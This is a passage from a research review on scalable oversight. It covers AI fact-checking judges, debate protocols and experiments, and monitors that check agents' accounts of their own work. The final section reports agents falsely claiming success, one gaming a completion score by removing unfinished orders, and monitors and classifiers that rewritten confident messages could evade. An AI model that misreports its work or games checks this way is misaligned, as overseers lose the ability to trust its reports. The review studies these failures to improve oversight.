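A probe still depends on earlier external checks for its labels. INTRA was trained on one dataset of questions about people, places and works, then tested on other questions of that kind and on eight datasets not used in training.

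### Small models with search against a large model without it

Averaged over the three small models and nine datasets, asking the model gave an AUROC of 0.720 and INTRA gave 0.733. Asking gave 0.775 when the model first read the top five Google search extracts. But GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 0.840 without search.

The averages hide where search helped. The table gives the AUROC on each dataset for Llama 3.1 and for GPT-4.1.

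| Claims | Llama, asked | Llama, INTRA | Llama, asked with search | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Facts about companies | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
| Famous and obscure subjects | 0.728 | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| Simple facts and altered versions | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.743 | 0.908 |
| Assorted statements by GPT-3 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.803 |
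| AI passages on popular subjects | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.727 | 0.870 |
| AI passages on subjects not in Wikipedia | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.710 | 0.818 |
| Real claims that people had fact-checked | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages | 0.519 | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.628 |

Llama did no better with search than from memory on seven of the nine datasets. Its whole average gain came from the datasets in the last two rows, which contain claims that real people made and fact-checkers investigated. These claims are probably closest to what a human overseer would want to look up. Many of the other datasets consist of short statements that researchers or AI models produced, often from templates, about facts that could easily have appeared in a model's training data.

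A larger model without search can beat a smaller model with search for two reasons. GPT-4.1 has stored more facts, so it needs to look up less. And a small model can still fail if the search extracts omit the crucial fact or if it misreads them. The search was also weak, since the model saw only five short extracts and never opened a page. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 with search, so the comparison gives no reason to stop a large model from searching. It does show that a large model without search might be a better choice than a small model with basic search, at least for claims about well-documented facts in English.

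Probes are attractive mainly because they are fast. INTRA took about 0.06 seconds per claim, while asking the model with search took nearly a second. That speed suits a developer who wants to score every sentence a model writes during training. INTRA beat even GPT-4.1 on famous and obscure subjects, but that result is misleading because INTRA had trained on claims of the same kind. On AI-written passages about popular subjects, it did worse than asking the model.

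### Where memory runs out

Language is one limit on AI judges. Without search, Llama did hardly better than guessing (0.519) on the claims in 25 languages, and GPT-4.1 reached only 0.628. This was the only dataset on which Llama with search beat GPT-4.1 without it. Small models also refused to answer, or did something similar, on up to 58% of claims in languages other than English.

Judging claims without sources can also fail when the subject is obscure. Vazhentsev and colleagues sorted one dataset by how often people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. Judging a claim by the probability of its wording worked better for more popular subjects and failed for the least popular ones.

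Models' memory is weakest on recent facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built, excluding events that had received worldwide attention. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered fewer than 2% correctly without search and between 28% and 43% with it. On an older set of search questions, six models answered between 20% and 45% correctly from memory alone in at least one of four attempts.

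These questions require producing an answer rather than checking a claim. A judge that guessed "true" or "false" about a proposed answer would be right about half the time, and it might identify a wrong answer without being able to supply the right one. The questions also require several steps, and human searchers solved only 31% of them. But a model with no information about an event has little basis for judging a claim about it, and it may reject a true report that contradicts its training data.

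A model's stated confidence can hide these gaps. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with how often they were right, and found the models consistently too confident. The average gap was about 24 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims and 39 points for GPT-4o-mini on claims that combine several facts.

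Wang and colleagues replaced the model's stated confidence with two other signals. The first is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to answering "true" and "false". If these are 0.90 and 0.08, the certainty score is 0.82. For the second, the model explains the claim several times assuming it is true and several times assuming it is false, and another program measures how much the explanations contradict each other. A model that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital will still name Canberra when told to assume that the capital is Sydney, so its explanations agree. A model that hasn't learned this will tend to support whichever assumption it is given, so its explanations conflict.

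Combining the two signals roughly halved the gap in both examples, to 13 and 21 points. An error of 21 points is still large, and neither signal can detect a false belief that the model holds firmly. The researchers' system answered from memory if both signals were high and searched for evidence otherwise. It usually beat an earlier system that relied on stated confidence, but it also searched in a different way, so better confidence estimates may not explain all of the improvement.

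### Checking real claims from memory and on the web

The largest measured benefit from searching comes from a test on claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system built around Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a home graphics card. The model plans web searches, summarises each article it finds, combines the summaries, searches again if something is missing, and gives a verdict. The system ignored pages published after the claim so that it could not read the fact-checkers' conclusion.

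On 500 claims, this system chose the correct verdict 76.4% of the time. Working from memory, the same small model was correct 52.0% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far larger model, was correct 53.2% of the time. Fact-checkers had refuted 61% of the claims, so answering "refuted" every time would have been more accurate than either model working from memory.

The ClaimCheck test differed from the one in the earlier table, where GPT-4.1 did well on real claims, so the two results may not conflict. Vazhentsev and colleagues used claims from the same collection but kept only those that were clearly supported or refuted, and measured whether a model ranked the false ones as more suspicious. ClaimCheck had to choose among four verdicts, including "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". A judge working from memory can only guess whether a search would turn up enough evidence. GPT-4.1 is also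 newer than GPT-4o. A model's memory may be good enough to pick out claims that deserve a closer look but too poor to settle them.

Search gave no such benefit on a test of legal claims. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge 500 statements in everyday language about US Supreme Court decisions. Each statement was supported, refuted or based on a ruling that the court later overturned. The model judged 60.0% of the statements correctly without search and 57.4% with search. It was also slightly worse at naming the relevant cases with search.

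Putta and colleagues blame search results that were only loosely relevant or that led to cases outside the dataset. Cases outside the dataset would lower the score for naming cases, but they do not explain wrong verdicts. Verdict accuracy fell by 13 statements out of 500, which could be chance. The prompt in both conditions also listed the names of the valid cases, which gave the model without search some help. The result is better evidence that open web search added little than that it did harm. Both scores were close to the 56% that a judge would get by calling every statement supported, so GPT-4o could not replace a lawyer when working from memory either.

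A search that finds nothing useful can do much more damage. In another of the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, six models answered questions using a document collection from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. On average, they answered 6% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26% when they had no search tool. One model fell from 44.5% to 8%. The models seem to have abandoned correct answers in favour of misleading leads, whereas a careful searcher would have kept an answer that nothing contradicted. People who looked up recent false stories had a similar problem, since the search engine returned few reliable pages.

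### Errors in finding evidence and errors in using it

When a judge with a search tool gets a claim wrong, it may have missed the evidence or misjudged it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) distinguished these errors by recording every passage that reached the judge. The judge, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, checked 293 claims, about two-thirds based on Wikipedia and the rest from professional fact-checks.

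The researchers first made searching easy by limiting it to small collections of passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence. A single search returned all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, and better search could not have corrected 56 of those errors because the judge already had the complete evidence.

In many of its errors, the system answered "not enough information" when the evidence supported or refuted the claim. This happened for 34 claims, and the evidence was complete for 33 of them. For 15 of those 33, the judge itself declined to give a verdict. For example, it did not accept that calling a film science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film. For the other 18, the judge gave a verdict, but the system's safety rules cancelled it.

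Those rules were meant to stop the system from giving verdicts it could not back up. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge found the passage that says the holiday honours them and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", though "refuted" would have matched the judge's reasoning. Another rule required extra checks on claims that reported somebody's words, and it wrongly covered "35% of revenue goes to states" because "states" can be a verb. On the professionally fact-checked claims, the rules reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%.

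Larger judges did not reliably do better. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for each claim. Depending on the model, they failed to reach a verdict on 8% to 38% of the claims that had a definite answer. The 9-billion-parameter model failed least often, and a 122-billion-parameter version failed more often. The researchers did not check that the evidence was complete, so withholding a verdict may sometimes have been reasonable.

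They then made the search realistic by using all of Wikipedia for the Wikipedia claims and thousands of archived web pages for the others, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

| Claims | Accuracy with chosen evidence | Accuracy with the full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | 81% | 62% |
| Wikipedia claims written to be difficult | 74% | 57% |
| Professionally fact-checked claims | 65% | 36% |

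The judge lacked much of the evidence for the professionally fact-checked claims. For 93 of the 99 claims, it received nothing from at least one page that the fact-checkers had cited, although other pages may sometimes have been enough. The system's accuracy was 36%, far below the 66% it would have scored by always answering "refuted".

On the Wikipedia claims, by contrast, the system lost accuracy only on the 65 labelled "not enough information", where it went from 49 right with the small collections to 14 with all of Wikipedia. It got 101 of the 128 claims with a definite answer right in both conditions. The small collections often contained nothing on the subject, so it was easy to say that evidence was lacking. All of Wikipedia contained plenty of related pages, which the judge used to reach firm verdicts. The researchers did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified and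 the labels wrong. If most were unjustified, an overseer with a search tool risks mistaking related material for proof, a risk that an overseer without one does not face.

Letting an agent choose its own searches did not measurably improve accuracy over a single search, though it took about nine model calls per claim instead of about one. On 714 Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%, a difference that could be chance. Small differences in this study are weak evidence anyway, because the judge sometimes changed its verdict when given an identical request.

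How carefully a model reads what it finds may matter more. Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck on 100 claims with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The system could search the web in both cases, but it was right on 75% of the claims with reasoning and only 54% without. The lower score is about the same as the model's score from memory on the full set of 500 claims.

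## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source

An AI judge without documents has nobody to point out what a claim leaves out. Debate adds an opponent that knows the subject and wins by exposing the other side's mistakes. To test how much this helps, researchers have often let both debaters read a text that the judge cannot see.

### How a debate narrows to one point

Suppose two AI systems debate when the Harlow Street library opened. The first answers 1962 and cites a plaque in the reading room. The second answers 1926 and says the plaque marks an extension. The first replies that a private club ran the library until 1962, so it did not yet belong to the town. The second says the town council's minutes record that the council paid a librarian in March 1926. The first denies that the minutes record this.

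The judge can now settle the dispute by reading one page of minutes, without studying the library's history. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, a debater who switches to a new line of argument loses, so the debate follows one line instead of covering everything either side could say.

A judge who cannot get the minutes is left with two conflicting assertions. The debate has made the external check much easier but has not replaced it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a computer program that also ends with an external check. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer cites the manual for a software package that the function uses. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the package. The judge can then look up which version is installed, without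 understanding the rest of the program.

### What debate can achieve in theory

If the last point in a debate is a calculation, the judge can settle it without a source. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose a debater claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. The debater splits the total into four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The opponent says that the count for 9 to 16 is wrong.
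2. The debater splits that count into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The opponent challenges the count for 13 to 16.
3. The debater claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. The opponent challenges 15–16.
4. The debater has to name the prime and chooses 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rejects the original total.

The judge only had to add a few numbers and check whether a single number was prime. A false total must have at least one false part, so an honest opponent always has something to challenge. Each challenge halves the range, so exposing a false count of the primes up to a million would take about 20 challenges.

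Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect debaters lets a judge settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, though it may take a very long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of moves is limited. If one debater argued unopposed, the same judge could settle only problems whose answers come with a proof short enough to check, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

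The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, that the judge gets the final step right, and that an honest debater can carry out enormous computations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the last assumption. In its version, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses far more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check, which gives up much of the advantage of narrowing.

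### Arguments too tangled to refute

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater multiplies two huge primes and claims that the result is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding its factors. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the claims is false but cannot tell the judge which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it has also arisen unplanned in experiments.

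Their solution, *prover-estimator debate*, does not require the honest side to find the mistake. A prover divides its claim into parts, and an estimator says how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Suppose a claim has ten essential parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false, which makes the whole claim false, and give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover then cannot reliably find a probability to attack.

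This method sometimes rejects true claims. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose two-thirds of all studies of a drug find that it works. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%. But an argument with 100 essential steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, would fail about 63% of the time. The estimator can defeat such an argument even when it is correct.

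In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a new version of the paper that corrected an error in their main theorem by redefining stability. The method still relies on a human to judge the final small point, so if that point is what the council's minutes contain, the human needs to read the minutes.

### From hidden pixels to hidden stories

In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, a small image classifier had to judge which handwritten digit was in an image it could not see. Two debaters claimed different digits and took turns revealing six pixels in total, which they could choose but not alter. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. After a debate, it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer. The researchers wanted to know how people could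 judge systems that think better than they do, but few such systems existed, so they tested debaters that knew more than the judge.

Later experiments replaced the images with science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. With only the story, workers were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Accuracy rose to between 72% and 74% when workers also saw short passages supporting each answer, selected by people who had read the whole story. Adding a written argument for each answer lowered accuracy slightly, to between 68% and 72%.

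Parrish and colleagues then added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges now had five minutes per decision. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and selected passages, and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. This difference could be due to chance, but the arguments clearly did not help much.

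Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judges. Most of their debaters were students on a university debating team. The judges could ask questions and choose when to stop, and they were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the contrast with the earlier studies to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and judges who knew much less than the debaters because they could not read any of the story.

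When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

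Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used more persuasive AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most convincing one. This time, debate clearly outperformed consultancy with both human and AI judges.

| Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
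| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues also found that when models were more persuasive, AI judges were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but in consultancies it mostly helped the consultant defend a wrong answer.

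### What verified quotations contribute

In both hidden-story studies, the software gave judges a narrow external check by marking word-for-word quotations as genuine. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only marked quotations. The judges did not need to see the story, but the software needed a copy that the debaters could not alter.

Judges needed very little of the text. Michael and colleagues' debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or about 1,000 characters, and their consultancies revealed 5.8%. Judges reached the right answer less reliably in consultancies, even though they saw more of the story, because nobody could object to a misleading selection of quotes. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate can quote it. The most common problem in debates,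 found in 46% of wrong verdicts, was that the honest debater did not use the best evidence available. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition.

An external check can also discourage lying even when nobody uses it. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. If one says that a certain pixel is green and it isn't, the other can reveal it and win. Declining to reveal it therefore amounts to admitting that it is green. An overseer who can look up only one fact per debate could use the same rule, provided the debaters know the lookup is reliable.

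### How much accuracy the judges lost

After a debate, judges who could not read the story made about two to three times as many errors as readers of the full story. Michael and colleagues' judges were wrong after 16% of human debates, compared with an estimated 7.5% for someone who had read the story. Khan and colleagues' AI judges were wrong 24% of the time after a debate and 7.5% of the time with the full story. Debate still closed 62% of the gap between these AI judges' accuracy without help and their accuracy with the full story, while consultancy closed 13%.

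Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could not read the source, reached 88% accuracy, compared with 89% for people who could. The loss may be larger than one percentage point, because the readers took part in an earlier study with less carefully filtered questions. Khan and colleagues therefore treat 89% as the minimum a reader would score. If readers would have reached Michael and colleagues' estimate of 92.5%, being unable to read the source lowered the judges' accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

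The judges' confidence was not a reliable way to identify the remaining errors. In the human debates, when judges gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct, they were right only 88% of the time.

An overseer with no trusted copy of the source would probably lose more than these figures suggest, because a debater could invent quotations. The opponent could object, but the overseer would have to decide which debater to believe.

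### Debates with no hidden text

Kenton and colleagues extended debate to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of these tasks when consultants argued for a randomly assigned side. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

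Carro and colleagues ran debates on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no hidden text to quote. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancies, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be chance.

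The people who read debates started out with accuracy below 50%. Guessing at random after the debate would have raised it to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the observed gain. Their final accuracy was also far below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story experiments. The lack of verified quotations may explain only part of that gap, because the questions were also different.

Two ways of using these human judgments worked better. When small groups voted and more confident members counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a larger sample that included people from group discussions, counting only answers given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but reduced coverage to 27.6%.

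AI judges already knew most of the answers, and debate had mixed effects on them.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72% | 48% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 were statistically significant. A judge that can already give the right answer has little to gain from an equally fluent argument against it.

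*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate judgments in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence in their mistaken judgments rose about twice as much with consultancy as with debate.

A single persuasive model is most likely to mislead people who are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true and false answers in conversation, and were equally persuasive for both when people had little confidence in their own answer. People who were already confident in the true answer were harder to talk out of it. Overseers who know the subject well may therefore be able to resist a dishonest consultant, but they are also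 the overseers who least need advice.

### Debate as help with an internal check

Debate can also help with problems where the judge has all the necessary information but might overlook a mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. For example, the critic might name an input that makes a program give the wrong result, and the judge could then trace the program on that input.

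The researchers tested five pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair as proposer and critic and the weaker one as judge. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The share of wrong solutions the judge approved also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the improvement, and further rounds added nothing.

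In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and its presence made the judge less careful. Without a critic, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, because it tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both problems before relying on debate.

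### Whether hidden texts model real gaps in ability

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding a text is a poor way to simulate oversight of a more capable AI system. A judge who can't read the story lacks a few facts and can understand them as soon as someone quotes them, whereas a judge facing a more capable system may have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap.

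The objection is strong if the aim is to supervise systems that reason better than people do. But an overseer who understands the subject but lacks the documents is in almost the same position as a judge in a hidden-story experiment. For that overseer, the experiment's verified quotations are less realistic than its hidden story.

Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative to debate on expert-level exam questions, using a judge weaker than the models. Two models that disagreed looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and each could switch to the other's answer. Judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with ordinary debate. However, the models sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and a weak judge will then usually accept it. The researchers assume that the models are trying to find the truth, so the method offers little protection against a dishonest one.

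Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using the judge's accuracy as the measure of success. A judge who always believes an AI system that happens to be honest 90% of the time will be right on at least 90% of the questions the system can answer, but the system has no incentive to remain honest. The researchers therefore measure how much more credit a system earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions, some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge never did. The advantage for arguing the true answer was largest under debate. Consultancy did worse than having the judge ignore the models and answer alone, perhaps because a consultant that can reply to the judge's questions has more opportunities to mislead.

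Debate still depends on having a capable judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested many combinations of AI judges and debaters. On three of their four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not much better at deceiving judges. They then estimated that if the debater were 400 Elo points stronger than the judge, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with no more than 13.5% in the three other oversight games they studied. (In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91% against the weaker player.)

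### When questioning a single model is enough

Zhang and colleagues set out conditions under which questioning a single model can justify accepting its claim. The model's explanations do not count as evidence. The user must run checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim could pass it, whatever the model says. There must also be a limit on how often the user makes a mistake when checking. The user decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim if it fails a check or time runs out.

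Some mathematical claims meet these conditions. Suppose a model gives an answer for the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). A randomised test called Freivalds' check takes much less work than repeating the multiplication and misses a wrong answer at most half the time. Five independent runs of the test would all miss a wrong answer at most 1 time in 32.

The method works less well when one small fault could make a claim false. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule by comparing randomly chosen requirements with the records for speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks 20 of its 200 requirements, 29 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a fault. If it breaks only one, the same chance takes about 600 random checks, so it would be quicker to check all 200 in order. Either way, the organiser needs records that the model did not write.

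Ordinary follow-up questions come with no such limit on errors. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

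## Monitors that read an AI agent's account of its own work

An AI agent usually finishes a task by reporting what it did, for example that it issued the refund, ran the tests or read all the files. The agent's work leaves traces, so a monitor checking the report may be in a better position to verify it than a judge who cannot read the story under debate. What the monitor can verify depends on which traces it sees.

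### Report, log and system state

Suppose an agent that handles requests for the Harlow Street library tells a reader, "I've renewed your book until 14 March." A monitor that sees only this message, the *report*, is making an internal check, because the agent wrote everything the monitor sees.

The monitor might also see the *log*, which records each command the agent gave and each reply from the library's software. The agent still chooses which commands to give, and so which replies appear. But if other software keeps the log, the agent cannot add a renewal it never requested. If the log shows that the agent only looked up the loan, the monitor can tell that the report is false.

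The monitor could also open the loans database and read the due date. The agent can alter this *system state* only by changing the database, so persuasive wording has no effect on it. The database can also reveal a failure that isn't in the log, such as a renewal that the software accepted and later cancelled.

Some misleading reports contain no false statement. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes an agent that had to process six orders and was scored on the share of its list it completed. It processed three, removed the other three from the list and got a perfect score. Its report was literally true. Another agent honestly tried the task and made mistakes, but overstated its accuracy in its report. A monitor reading only the two reports could easily suspect the wrong agent.

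### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent says it completed a task but the system state shows it did not. The main dataset contains 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families. A program compared each final state with the correct one and found 1,730 failures.

Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for set phrases. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "all set" indicated false success, and ones such as "I cannot" indicated honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Manual review confirmed 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, but the sample excluded the ambiguous messages, which made up a fifth of all failures.

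False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms. The simulated telecoms customers could check whether a fix had worked, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani does not treat this as established, because telecoms was the only such domain and had just 15 false successes.

These percentages are shares of failures, not of all claims of success. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and falsely claimed success in 616. If they also claimed success in every successful run, about 7% of all their claims of success were false.

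In a second dataset, coding agents used simulated apps for tasks such as payments and shopping, and recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with an entry. Advani included only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail". Two other designs recorded "success" every time they finished, so an overseer could not tell from their entries whether they had succeeded.

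Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared two agents on the same 361 desktop-computer tasks.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 | 113 |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Share of claims that were correct | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Declarations of failure | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success on 64 of them. In one failed run it wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that it was done. Its claims also became less reliable as runs got longer, falling from 88% correct within ten steps to 41% after fifty.

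The researchers conclude that greater capability removed the agent's willingness to report trouble, but two agents are too few to show this. The stronger system also had a separate first stage that correctly refused 20 impossible tasks, and the table does not count these refusals as declarations of failure.

The weaker agent's 142 declarations may not show much honesty either. It claimed success in 214 runs and reached the 100-step limit in 147, which accounts for all 361 runs. Most of the declarations therefore probably came from runs that had used up their steps, and the software may have recorded some of them automatically. The comparison suggests that an overseer cannot rely on a capable agent to report its failures. It is weaker evidence that less capable agents are more honest.

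### What judges and trained classifiers respond to

Advani's AI judges read the full customer-service logs but still did little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. The best result, an AUROC of 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.58 with the message included, and only 0.63 when it was also told which actions the agent should have taken. The judges also tended to rate failed runs as more complete when the agent ended with a confident claim than when it admitted failure.

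Simple trained classifiers did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that appear in few runs. The most useful included "has been", "successfully", "refund of" and "I cannot". The classifiers never look anything up, but to learn which wording tends to accompany failure, they need examples that somebody has already checked against the database.

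Part of their advantage may come from how Advani made the labels. Every false success contained one of the set phrases, but a real success did not have to, since the agent was sometimes right to refuse a request. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising the phrases. Advani separately tried removing the 30 most useful words and word pairs and hiding the closing message, and neither lowered the score much. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, because other words in a conversation can reveal the kind of request.

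The classifiers scored an AUROC of 0.95 on the app tasks, but the test was easy. Every run had failed, and the classifier only had to tell agents that recorded "success" from agents that recorded "fail", which a monitor could have read from the database entry. The best judge scored 0.54, but Advani had asked the judges whether the agent completed its task. Since no agent had, a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored about 0.5.

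Advani also reports that, when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the published figures imply that about 7% of the runs used to test the classifier were false successes, compared with nearly half of those used to test the judge. Even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of its false successes by flagging 10% of runs. The AUROC scores, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not to decide alone.

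The classifiers would probably fail against an agent that adapts to evade them. Their scores fell to 0.70 or lower when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, and to 0.73 or lower when they were trained on runs by 2024 models and tested on runs by newer ones. No agent in these tests was trying to avoid detection.

Advani also had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success. The classifier gave only 10 of the rewritten runs more than a 50% chance of being false successes. Advani counts those 10 as the classifier's mistakes, but by the study's definition all 50 were now false successes, so the classifier missed 40.

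The monitor in the *CURA* study has a similar weakness. It looks for signs of trouble such as long runs, unusual screen changes and phrases like "going in circles". It caught 42% of failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successes. However, it missed most failures that ended quickly and quietly. Kumar and colleagues advise developers never to train an agent against the monitor, because the agent could learn to hide the signs without doing better work.

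### When reading the work is enough

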